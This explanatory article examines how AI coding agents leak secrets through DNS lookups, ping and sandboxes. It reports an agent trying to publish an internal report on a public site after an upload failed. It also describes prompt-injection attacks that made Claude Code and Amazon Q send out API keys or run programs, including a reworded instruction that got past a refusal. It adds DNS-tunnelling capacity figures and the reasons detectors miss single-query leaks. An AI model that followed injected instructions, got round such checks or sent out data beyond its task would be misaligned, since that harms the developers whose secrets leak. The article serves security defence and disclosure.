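# DNS Lookups, Shell Commands and Code Sandboxes as Outbound Data Channels for AI Agents

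## How a coding agent can send data out

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) to finish a task. An agent that can read private files and run commands can also leak what it has read, sometimes through commands that few people think of as sending anything. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a 2025 post on a security research blog, gives an example. The researcher put instructions for the agent in a source code file and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyse the file. The agent followed the instructions and took an API key, a secret string that gives software access to a paid or private service, from the project's .env file, where programmers often keep such secrets. It then ran ping, a command that checks whether another machine is reachable, using a machine name made up of the stolen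 key followed by a domain that the researcher controlled.

Before ping can contact a machine by name, the computer has to look up the machine's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. That lookup carried the key to the researcher's server, whether or not the ping itself arrived. Claude Code did not ask the user's permission because its list of supposedly safe commands was too broad, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Anthropic fixed that flaw within two weeks of the report, but the wider problem of exfiltration (moving data out to someone not entitled to it) remains.

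### What an agent can reach

Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own machine, with access to that person's files, shell and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a coding agent is of limited use without such access. Claude Code can therefore read private data, including the source code and the .env file, and often the keys and cloud credentials in the home directory that give access to other machines.

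A cloud-hosted coding agent works unattended in a container or virtual machine that the vendor runs, so it can't reach the developer's laptop. It can still reach the repository and may be able to reach the passwords that the project needs. In the cloud version of OpenAI's agent Codex, configured secrets are available only during container setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

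A code interpreter is a tool that runs code written by a chat assistant or agent, usually on the provider's servers. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how ChatGPT starts a Linux container when a conversation needs one and stores uploaded and generated files in a folder there. Claude's equivalent gets a new file system for each session and cannot access the user's disk. This leaves less to steal than on a laptop, but uploaded files can still be private, as a payroll spreadsheet is, and the model can copy any part of the conversation into the code it writes.

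Both kinds of tool may run inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses running code can reach. If Codex runs git, a package manager or a test suite, those programs inherit the same limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Code inside a sandbox can often still read secrets. By default, Anthropic lets sandboxed commands in Claude Code read the entire computer, apart from certain denied directories, and restricts only where they can write. Unless the user also blocks reading, keeping secrets from leaving depends on the network limits. Claude Code's sandbox is also off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules.

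### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributes the danger to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make an agent with all three send out private data, and most coding agents have all three in normal use.

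The second condition matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. A language model receives the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Jailbreaking differs in that the user is the one trying to trick the model.

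Attackers can hide instructions for a coding agent in many places. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists code comments, README files, bug reports, package manifests and the rules files that set out how agents should behave in a project. Developers routinely open other people's repositories, so an attacker can get text in front of an agent without breaking into anything.

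Training has made models harder to fool. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 have a success rate of roughly 0.1% after one attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. An attacker who plants text in a popular repository gets many attempts, but may not see the responses needed to adapt the text.

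A leak can also start without any hidden instructions. A malicious package (a software library written or altered to do harm) runs as ordinary code once the agent installs it, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything further. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison imagines a library whose documentation tells users to fetch some model files with a helper tool before running the tests. The helper tool steals data. A careful human colleague might follow the same instructions, and Willison doubted that any automatic check of the agent's commands could catch the theft.

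An agent can also send data out by mistake, without being attacked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. Willison's three conditions apply to theft, but an accident requires only two of them, private data and a way out.

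This is one reason to focus on the agent's ability to send data out. The other is that the remaining two conditions are hard to give up, since private data is usually what the agent is there to work on, and a programmer who never read outside code would get little done. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove. Vendors seem to agree, since they fixed most of the leaks he had collected by mid-2025 by closing the specific route the data had taken. But he also calls the possible routes almost limitless. Data can leave through any tool that can request a web page or load an image, or through a DNS lookup.

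### How a lookup carries data

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots, and whoever holds example.com can put any label in front of it. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) gives the size limits as 63 bytes for a label and 255 for a whole name, which is enough for a typical API key. Suppose a program in a sandbox asks for the address of blue.example.com, where "blue" stands for the data someone wants to get out. The lookup then runs as follows, according to *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021), a document edited for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards.

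1. The program passes the name to software on its own machine, which sends the question to a resolver, the server that looks up domain names on the machine's behalf. An employer, an internet provider or a cloud company usually runs it.
2. The resolver checks its cache, a store of recent answers. If the answer is there, the resolver returns it and the lookup ends.
3. If not, the resolver asks one of the root servers at the top of the system, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com.
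4. The resolver puts the question to the authoritative name server for example.com, the server that gives the final answer for the domain and therefore sees queries for names under it. This server replies.
5. The resolver stores the reply and passes it back to the program.

The owner of example.com chooses who runs the server in step 4 and can have it log every question. "Blue" is now in the log. The sandbox has exchanged messages only with its own resolver, so a firewall that blocks every connection from the sandbox to example.com does not stop the data. The data has already arrived by the time the server replies, so it makes no difference whether the server sends back an address or reports that no such name exists.

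The owner's log may not show which machine sent a query, because queries normally arrive from the resolver's address, but a thief who has a working key probably doesn't need that information. The authoritative server also doesn't receive repeated queries that the resolver can answer from its cache. A name built around a stolen key is almost certainly new, though, so it won't be in the cache.

Some resolvers now send out less of each name than they used to. Bortzmeyer, Dolmans and Hoffman (2021), in *DNS Query Name Minimisation to Improve Privacy*, set out the standard for this. Each server along the way receives only as much of the name as it needs to make its referral. Applied to the example, with an empty cache, the difference looks like this:

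| Server the resolver asks | Name sent in the traditional way | Name sent with minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Root | blue.example.com | com |
| .com | blue.example.com | example.com |
| example.com | blue.example.com | blue.example.com |

The last row is the same in both columns because the domain's own server needs the full name to answer, even with minimisation. Minimisation hides the full name only from the servers that pass the question along. In a leak, the domain's own server is the recipient, so minimisation does not prevent the leak. Encrypted DNS does not prevent it either, because it hides a query from eavesdroppers on the network but leaves it readable to the servers that handle it.

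### Asking the user or filtering the network

To prevent leaks, agent developers have relied on asking the user before a command runs and on limiting where a running command can send traffic. Products often combine these two controls, but they depend on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

Asking about every command would make an agent unbearable to use, so agents come with an approval list of shell commands they may run without asking. Many of these are called read-only commands and classed as harmless because they change no local files, even if they send network traffic, as ping does. The list's safety therefore depends on whether whoever wrote it thought about the network as well as the disk. It also depends on whether the text of a command reveals what the command will do, which is doubtful for an instruction as ordinary as "run the tests", since the tests can contain any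 code.

Permission requests also work only if the user reads them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read them. An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with that of a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less because the projects were not their own, but that would not easily explain the decline over a session.

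Anthropic responded by giving the decision to a classifier, a separate automatic check that allows or blocks each action. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands and let the rest through. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The classifier is a better reviewer than a tired human, but both judge a command before it runs.

An egress filter decides which network traffic may leave, and does not depend on anyone's judgement of the command. The strictest version blocks everything, and Codex runs local commands without network access by default. A common compromise is a domain allowlist, the list of internet domains a sandbox may contact. To enforce it, the sandbox must send all its web traffic through an egress proxy, a server that checks each destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for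 Claude Code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that combines filtering with approval. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The case for filtering is strongest when the agent has no reason to be suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a model or classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have worked.

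Filtering also relies on weak assumptions, one of which is that a permitted destination is safe. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make it upload a user's files to those servers with an attacker's account key. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its allowlist. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable at that domain.

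The filter must also be in the path of the traffic. If the sandbox sends its DNS queries directly to a resolver, a proxy that blocks web requests to unknown domains cannot block those queries.

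## DNS tunnels and package callbacks before AI agents

People were sending data out through DNS long before coding agents existed. In April 1998, Oskar Pearson posted a description of the method, with working code, to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. *DNS Tunnel* (Pearson, 1998) showed how to run a remote session using only DNS lookups, for networks that block direct connections between office machines and the internet but still let those machines look up names. Pearson had not heard of anyone doing this before.

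A program inside the network looks up names under a domain whose authoritative name server Pearson controls. When Pearson wants a session, the server replies with an agreed IP address. The program then starts a shell and sends the shell's output in the next names it looks up. Pearson's keystrokes travel back as the IP addresses in the answers. A DNS server can only answer queries, so the program has to keep sending them even when it has no output. Carrying data inside DNS queries and answers is called DNS tunnelling. Pearson wrote the code to get into an internal network from home, but pointed out that someone could turn it into a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one.

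In September 2000 Slashdot's *IP Tunneling Through Nameservers* announced a fuller version that could carry any internet traffic. It appealed to people as a way to get free internet access. Some toll-free dial-up numbers, including Microsoft's, restricted callers to a few chosen servers but still let them use a name server.

The news worried network administrators. One asked on a mailing list for developers of BIND, the DNS server software, whether it would help to let only a company's own DNS servers send queries outside. In *FYI*, Vixie (2000) replied that this would only add another hop. The tunnel works as long as DNS data gets through, whichever machine passes it along and even if that machine rewrites the messages. Vixie gave the same answer about using the firewall itself as the DNS server. A firewall could still keep outsiders out, because the tunnel needs a cooperating program on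 the inside, but it could no longer stop a determined insider from sending information out.

Van Horenbeeck's *DNS tunneling* credits Dan Kaminsky's talk at the 2004 Defcon hacker conference with making the method famous. Kaminsky also played a talk radio broadcast over DNS, according to USENIX's *Musings*. By 2008 hobbyists could tunnel with ready-made tools, and that year *DNS Tunneling made easy* recommended the method for getting past the login pages of public Wi-Fi hotspots. Many hotspots redirected web requests to the login page but let all DNS traffic through.

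### How much data fits in a name

The original DNS standard, *RFC 1035* (Mockapetris, 1987), limits a label to 63 bytes and a whole name to 255. The 255 bytes include a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end, so a name written with dots between its labels has at most 253 characters.

Suppose the receiving server answers for t.example.com, a suffix of 13 characters. Subtracting the suffix and the dot before it from the 253-character limit on a domain name leaves 239 characters. Each label can hold at most 63 characters, so the data needs four labels, separated by three dots. That leaves 236 characters for data.

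The number of bytes those characters can carry depends on the encoding. DNS allows any byte in a name, but Mockapetris recommends letters, digits and hyphens because other characters cause trouble in many programs. DNS also treats "A" and "a" as the same letter. Most resolvers pass capitals on unchanged, but some deliberately scramble upper and lower case to defend against forged answers. This rules out base64, a common encoding that needs both cases.

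Base32 uses 32 symbols, the 26 letters and six digits. Each symbol encodes five bits, so 236 characters hold 1,180 bits, or 147 whole bytes. The Tor Project, which has studied DNS as a way around censorship, calculates about 140 bytes for a 20-byte suffix. Hexadecimal is simpler but uses two characters per byte, so 236 characters hold only 118 bytes.

| Data to send | Queries in base32 | Queries in hexadecimal |
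|---|---|---|
| 40-byte key | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000-byte file | 69 | 85 |
| 1,000,000-byte file | 6,803 | 8,475 |

The 40-byte key becomes 64 characters in base32, one more than a DNS label can hold, so it takes up two labels of the same query.

Longer transfers require keeping track of the pieces. If two pieces of a file are identical, they produce the same name, and the resolver may answer the second query from its cache instead of passing it on. Queries can also get lost, because most travel over UDP, a protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery. A machine that gets no reply in time sends its query again, so the receiver may see some pieces twice or in the wrong order.

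A counter in each name solves these problems, because it makes every name new and shows where each piece belongs. A two-byte counter reduces the capacity to 145 bytes per query. The 10,000-byte file still takes 69 queries, and the megabyte takes about 6,900, or eleven and a half minutes at ten queries a second. Stealing a large database at that rate would be tedious, but it is fast enough for stealing a password.

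DNS answers can confirm that data has arrived. In a session the Tor Project recorded with OzymanDNS, a tool from Kaminsky's talk, the program split 273 bytes into pieces of 110, 110 and 53. The server's answer to a data query gave the number of bytes it had received.

DNS answers can also carry data back, usually more than a query can carry out. An ordinary address record, the kind Pearson used, holds only four bytes, but a TXT record, meant for descriptive text, can hold far more. RFC 1035 limits a UDP message to 512 bytes, but a later extension allows larger ones, and 4,096 bytes is a common setting. The server can also give its answers a lifetime of zero so that resolvers do not cache them. An attacker needs the answers to send commands to a machine from outside, but can ignore them when only stealing a key.

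### Malware and SUNBURST

Some criminal uses of DNS needed very little capacity. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) lists nine malware families that used DNS between 2011 and 2017. One of them, FrameworkPOS, stole details of 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. It read card details from the memory of infected machines and put each card's data into a name under the attackers' domain, which it then looked up. Each query was complete in itself, so the malware did not need the two-way session that a tunnelling tool sets up.

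The SUNBURST backdoor of 2020 used DNS to sort through its victims. Attackers had hidden it in a digitally signed component of Orion, software made by SolarWinds, so customers installed it themselves. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) reports that the backdoor waited about two weeks after installation. It then looked up names containing an identifier for the machine and the encoded name of the victim's internal network, with random pauses of up to nine hours between lookups.

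The attackers' name server read the victim's identity from the query and replied with an ordinary-looking IP address. Without connecting to that address, the backdoor checked which range it fell into and, depending on the range, kept waiting, became active or shut down for good. To begin a full intrusion, the name server sent a CNAME record, which normally gives the real name behind an alias but here gave the name of a second server. The backdoor then used ordinary web traffic to receive detailed commands from that server and send files back.

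SUNBURST therefore sent very little over DNS. It encoded the network names with its own version of base32. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* explains that this ensured only valid domain-name characters appeared. Some network names were too long for one query. Cloudflare's *A quirk in the SUNBURST DGA algorithm* (2020) shows how the backdoor split such a name across two queries and included the machine's identifier in both so that the attackers could rejoin the halves.

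The queries also left a record that other people could read. Some companies collect past DNS queries from many networks, and Prevasio's *Sunburst Backdoor, Part II* (2020) used such a collection to decode a list of victims. Eckels and colleagues advised organisations to search their own DNS logs for their names. If someone kept the logs, they can help a victim work out what leaked, but they can also spread the leak, because base32 is not encryption and anyone with the logs can decode it. A company that finds an API key in its old queries should replace the key even if the attacker's server is gone.

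### Pings and blocked web requests

Ordinary commands can leak a name without any tunnelling software, as ping did in the attack on Claude Code. Ping first looks up the name's address through DNS, then sends test packets to that address using ICMP, a protocol for network tests and error reports. Security specialists have long worried about these packets, which can carry hidden data, and another USENIX column passed on a researcher's advice to block all ICMP at the firewall. That would stop the packets but not the DNS lookup.

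A web request usually begins with a DNS lookup too, because the program needs an IP address before it can connect. Security testers check whether they can trick a web server into contacting other machines by giving it a URL under a domain they monitor and watching for traffic. PortSwigger's *Blind SSRF vulnerabilities* notes that a DNS lookup often arrives with no web request after it. This happens because a network filter blocked the server's connection but allowed the lookup, since so many other things depend on DNS.

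An error message about a blocked connection is therefore weak evidence that no data got out. The URL path and the contents of the request stay inside, since the program sends them only after it connects, but an attacker who expects a filter can put the data in the hostname. If the program instead passes the hostname to a proxy without looking it up first, the proxy can check the name against its rules before anything queries DNS.

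### Birsan's packages

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how far such lookups could reach into large companies. Companies often write software packages for internal use and keep them in a private package registry, a server from which tools such as pip and npm download libraries. Birsan found names of internal packages that nobody had claimed on the public registries and uploaded his own packages under those names. Some tools then installed his packages instead of the internal ones. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, gives the example of a pip option that makes the tool check both registries and install whichever package has the higher version number, so an outsider could get a package installed by giving it a high number. Birsan called the technique dependency confusion.

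npm lets a package run a script during installation, so Birsan's script could collect information about the machine before anyone used the package. He chose DNS to send the information back because he expected most of his targets to be deep inside well-protected networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Hacks Apple and Microsoft*. The script encoded the data in hexadecimal and put it into queries for a domain whose authoritative name server he ran.

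Queries came back from inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple, Google, Microsoft, after compromising upstream software packages* quotes Birsan as saying that Shopify's build system installed his package within hours of the upload and tried to run the code. MacRumors' *researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021) reports that every package carried a disclaimer. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the companies' mistakes ranged from errors by individual developers to badly configured build servers. Birsan received over $130,000 in rewards for finding them.

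These results show that build servers and developers' machines at some of the richest technology companies in the world could send DNS queries to outside servers, and that installing a package was enough to trigger them. They don't measure what share of companies would have blocked the queries, because Birsan couldn't distinguish a company that blocked them from one that never installed the package.

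Criminals who write malicious packages seem to need DNS less often. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) examined 370 malicious Python packages and labelled 2,962 pieces of code as harmful. Of these, 86% were in the installation script, and only three involved DNS tunnelling. Most developers' machines allow ordinary web requests, which are easier to use than DNS. DNS becomes more attractive when those requests are blocked.

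### Why a short leak is hard to detect

Defenders who can't block DNS can try to spot its misuse. *Detecting DNS Tunneling* (Farnham, 2013) divides detection methods into payload analysis, which looks at the contents of queries, and traffic analysis, which looks at patterns across many queries.

The contents of a DNS query are a poor guide to whether it is hostile. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) studied a day of traffic at an American national laboratory and counted 76,523 queries in which the part before the registered domain was at least 100 bytes long. Music, backup and antivirus software all produced long names that looked like gibberish. A spy, however, could send one bit a day by looking up either "www" or "mail" under a domain of their own, and nobody could recognise that query as hostile without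 knowing much more.

Paxson and colleagues therefore tried to limit how much data could leave unnoticed. For each machine and each domain, they compressed the day's query names, query types and timings with standard compression programs. The compressed size was an upper limit on the information the queries could have carried, because the originals could be fully recovered from the compressed data. Queries that compressed to more than 4 kilobytes a day went to a human analyst. The method found 59 confirmed tunnels in 230 billion lookups, and where the data identified individual machines, analysts received only one or two cases a week.

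To save computing time, they first ran a cruder check that never underestimates the information. For query names it uses this formula:

I = C + (L × log₂ D) / 8

Here I is the limit in bytes, L is the number of lookups, D is the number of different names among them and C is the total length of those different names. For the 40-byte key sent to t.example.com, the full name has 79 characters, and L and D are both 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so I is 79 bytes, far below the 4,096-byte threshold for inspection. Lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would still miss the key. In the researchers' test at an industrial laboratory, it would also have given analysts about 50 times as many domains to inspect.

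Nadler and colleagues went after slower leaks with machine learning. Their system gathers all the queries for a domain over several hours and measures, among other things, the average length of the names, the number of different names and their entropy. Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of characters in the text that are x, and the sum runs over all the different characters used. Encoded data tends to use many characters about equally often, so it scores higher than ordinary words. Other measures include the share of queries that ask for something other than an IP address, and the length of the longest English word in a name. A model trained only on normal traffic then flags domains with an unusual combination of these values, and the system blocks them.

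The researchers added simulated attacks to a week of real traffic from the network company Akamai, with a peak of 47 million queries an hour. The system caught two tunnelling tools and two pieces of malware, one of which was FrameworkPOS. Two earlier methods caught the tools but missed both pieces of malware. Over six days the system wrongly flagged 18 domains, 12 of which belonged to security services that send data over DNS for legitimate reasons. The test included only four attacks, but the comparison suggests that a detector built for tunnels can miss a steady stream of short messages.

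The system still needed a series of queries to detect anything. To keep the workload manageable, it ignored any domain with fewer than ten different subdomains in six hours. A single query containing an API key would not have been scored, and nine full queries in base32 could have carried about 1,300 bytes in each six-hour period without being examined. Removing that limit would not solve the problem, because a single name contains too little text for the statistics to work well. A 16-character string can't have an entropy above 4 bits per character however random it is, and plenty of harmless software looks up names containing similar strings.

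Detection can also come too late. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) criticises methods that analyse logs afterwards, because a lot of data can leave before anyone reacts, and proposes a faster method. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025) still lists low traffic volume among the reasons tunnels escape detection. Faster analysis can stop the transfer of a large file partway through, but a key is gone after the first query, so an alarm that needs a second query cannot prevent the theft.

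Detection may work better in a sandbox than across an office network. Thousands of office machines look up so many strange names that one more hardly stands out. A container that only runs a project's tests may need just a handful of domains, so a lookup of any other name would be suspicious. But with so short a list, a resolver that refuses all other names is more useful than an alarm, because it can stop the first query.

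## Early 2025: network commands approved as read-only

In early 2025, coding agents mostly ran on developers' own machines, where the DNS resolver would normally look up any domain name. Their makers relied heavily on permission requests but commonly let agents skip them for commands that change no files, such as listing a folder or searching source code.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how eight coding agents decided when to ask the user before running a command. The researchers did not name the products because they were still reporting flaws to the vendors. By default, six agents asked the user, one let the language model judge whether to ask, and one ran every command without asking. An agent with an approval list typically splits a command line into its separate commands and checks each against the list.

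Three of the agents came with a list of approved commands. One list had seven entries, including ls, which lists files, and cat, which prints a file's contents. Another had 15, including the search tools grep and find, and the third allowed a few uses of three programming tools. None of the lists included ping or a dedicated DNS tool, so not every vendor made the mistake of approving those commands.

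Approving any command that changes no files makes sense if the danger is an accident. As an example of a command that needs approval, Lee and colleagues give one that deletes everything in a folder, which neither ls nor ping can do. The rule makes less sense when an attacker may be choosing the command, because an attacker can steal files without changing them.

Programmers working on Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs in a terminal, disagreed early on about approving commands this way. The documentation said the default mode would ask about every shell command, but the code ran commands it classed as safe without asking. One contributor, Brayden Moon, called this a security risk and changed the code. Fouad Matin reversed the change on April 17, 2025, according to *Commit graph* (2025), a copy of the project's change log. The reversal's title describes the matter as "file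 read behavior".

### The Claude Code flaw

Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, found that Claude Code could leak data through ping. He first extracted the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, which described the agent's tools. The tool for reading files never required permission inside the project. The tool for shell commands usually did, but it ran whoami, which prints the current user's name, without permission, even when the command came from hidden instructions.

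Claude Code appeared to have a list of approved commands. Rehberger searched the program file on his own machine for "whoami" and found the list. According to Embrace The Red, he "felt lazy" and asked Claude to look for weak entries. Claude picked out ping, nslookup, host and dig, which all query DNS, so Anthropic could have found the problem by asking Claude the same question.

Claude refused when Rehberger asked directly for the secret in the .env file, so he reworded the instruction to hide which file he wanted, and Claude complied. He also got it to leak environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords.

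Claude also refused to contact well-known security-testing services such as oast.me and Burp Collaborator, which record incoming lookups so that testers can see whether an attack worked. But it accepted an ordinary domain that Rehberger owned. The refusals therefore hindered testers more than attackers, who can register an ordinary domain cheaply. A tester who tried only the usual services could have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

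Neither reading the key nor looking up a name changed any files, so neither step produced a permission request. The approval list covered each command separately, with no way to track that the name in the lookup had come from a private file, so a single approved command could send out an entire API key.

Rehberger reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and proposed removing the four commands from the list so that Claude Code would ask before running them. Anthropic reported it fixed on June 6, in version 1.0.4. According to the public advisory, the flaw came from an overly broad list, so the fix presumably shortened the list, though neither the advisory nor Rehberger's account describes the code change.

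The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284 in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its entry, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared on August 16, ten weeks after the fix. Few people were likely still exposed by then. Claude Code normally updates itself, and Anthropic had forced versions before 1.0.24 to update, according to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a database of flaws in open-source packages.

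The entry gives the flaw a high severity score, 7.1 out of 10. An attacker needed no account on the victim's machine, and the victim only had to use the agent normally. The score reflects high possible harm to confidentiality and none to the machine's integrity or availability. Claude Code's list of read-only commands did not guard against this harm because leaking data leaves the machine unchanged.

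The entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no known exploitation. That is mildly reassuring, but a theft that consists of one odd DNS lookup is easy to miss, so a few could have gone unnoticed.

### Two flaws in Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025 Rehberger reported similar problems in Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs inside code editors. Its VS Code extension had over a million downloads. Rehberger noticed that the agent ran ping without confirmation, so he searched its code for "ping", as he had with whoami. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, the code sorted commands into three categories, "readonly", "mutate" and "destructive", and the agent ran "readonly" commands without asking.

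Amazon Q classified both ping and find as read-only. The label was accurate for ping only in the sense that ping doesn't change files on disk. It was wrong for find even in that sense, because find has options that delete the files it finds and options that start another program. Amazon Q approved find regardless of its options, so anyone who could influence the agent could use find to run any program the developer could run.

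To demonstrate this, Rehberger put instructions in a comment in a source code file and asked Amazon Q to explain the file. The agent used `find` to open the computer's calculator, a standard harmless way to prove that an attacker can start programs. He then tried to make it fetch further commands from a web server. The agent's model, Claude 4, often refused to download files this way and recognised the request even when it was encoded. After several attempts, Rehberger disguised the request well enough that the model accepted it, and the agent installed a program that gave him remote control of the machine.

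The leak through ping was a separate flaw with a smaller effect, since it let an attacker copy data out but not take over the machine. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the two as separate reports in the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger's August 2025 series. Halfway through the series, Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that the reports already covered ten products or product families, all vulnerable to well-known kinds of prompt injection.

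Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, gave its own account on October 7 in bulletin AWS-2025-019. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the fixes came in two versions of the Language Server, a component that works behind the editor plugins:

- Version 1.22.0, released on July 17, requires confirmation for find, grep and echo. This closed the route to running other programs.
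- Version 1.24.0, released on July 29, requires confirmation for ping and dig. This closed the DNS leak.

For 12 days, an updated Amazon Q required confirmation before searching for files but could still send data out through ping without it. Fixing the file search first was sensible, because taking over a machine is worse than stealing a key from it. But both fixes added confirmation for commands that had run without it, and checking every read-only command for network use during the first fix would have caught ping as well.

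The bulletin also covers a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, that let injected instructions run code through settings files. AWS fixed it on August 1 in version 0.1.42, which asks for confirmation when the user has chosen Supervised mode.

Rehberger had suggested requiring approval for find either every time or only when the command included an option that starts programs or deletes files. He concluded from the changed code that Amazon had moved find into the "mutate" category, which requires approval even for a harmless search. According to *Commit graph*, OpenAI had chosen the narrower rule for Codex CLI on April 21. Codex kept automatically approving ordinary uses of find, but not those with options that write files or start programs.

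The narrower rule interrupts the user less, but whoever writes it has to know every dangerous option of every command, and OpenAI missed some. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records that Codex CLI before version 0.9.0 still approved ripgrep, a text-search tool, with options that make it start other programs. The entry appeared three months after the change to `find` and rates the flaw as medium severity (4.1).

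### Whether this counts as a vulnerability

Amazon fixed the find flaw 13 days after Rehberger reported it. Rehberger says that AWS asked him to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE identifier. AWS then decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". He did not understand what AWS meant, since his demonstration required only that a developer ask about a file.

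In its bulletin, AWS describes the find flaw as requiring an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". AWS seems to be arguing that running deliberately malicious code is not a vulnerability in the usual sense. If someone downloads a harmful program and starts it, the computer has worked as designed. Lee and colleagues give this view some support, calling an attacker who controls the whole project relatively strong because a malicious project can also attack its user through an ordinary code editor.

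That argument fits a build script better than a comment in a source file. The developer in Rehberger's demonstration asked what a file did, which is a sensible step before deciding whether to trust it. That question set off the attack, although the developer had not chosen to run anything. The whole project doesn't have to be malicious, either. Lee and colleagues point out that a trustworthy project can include someone else's code, and that an agent can also pick up instructions from a web page.

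Amazon had built a confirmation step into the shell tool so that the developer could decide what ran, but find could start any program without it. Rehberger noted that a model might also issue such a command by mistake or because of a backdoor in its training, so his case for confirmation holds even without an attacker.

AWS's description of the DNS leak is harder to follow. In its bulletin, AWS says that a developer had to accept a suggestion containing the injected command, but also that the command ran without confirmation. Perhaps "accept" means something the developer did earlier in the chat. AWS also calls the data at risk "metadata", while Rehberger refers to secrets in his title for the same report. A DNS query can carry either, and in Claude Code the same kind of command carried an API key.

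The refusal mattered because many companies use CVE identifiers to find software that needs updating. Rehberger worried that customers would never hear about the problem. They learned of it through the bulletin, almost 12 weeks after the first fix. Anthropic, by contrast, had published a CVE for a flaw that could only leak data. Rehberger adds that Microsoft issued one for a GitHub Copilot flaw with the same effect as the `find` flaw.

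AWS has since assigned CVEs to related flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, from June 2026, covers two problems in the Q Developer plugins that a malicious project could trigger. AWS therefore no longer rules out a CVE just because a flaw requires a malicious project, if that was ever its general policy.

Rehberger's conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) reports more than two dozen flaws in coding agents and lists missing human confirmation among the recurring design failures. Some vendors fixed their products quickly and assigned CVEs, while others responded late or not at all. The paper also criticises the industry for shifting responsibility to users. In its bulletin, AWS recommends that customers choose suitable security controls under its "shared responsibility" model.

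However, asking for confirmation offers limited protection. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved even a plainly dangerous command, and a ping to a long, unfamiliar hostname looks less alarming. AWS notes that invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands as well. Asking before running ping gives the user a chance to stop the leak, but this depends on the user recognising that a hostname can contain a stolen key.

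### Changing nothing and sending nothing

A command can have two kinds of side effect. A local side effect is a lasting change to the machine it runs on, such as a deleted file. A network side effect is traffic that leaves the machine, and that traffic may contain data. A command can have either one without the other, as some common commands show:

| Command | Usual purpose | Can it change local files? | Can it send data out? |
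|---|---|---|---|
| ls, cat, grep | List, print or search files | No | No |
| rm | Delete files | Yes | No |
| find | Search for files | Yes, with some options | Yes, by starting another program |
| ping | Check whether a machine is reachable | No | Yes, through DNS and test packets |
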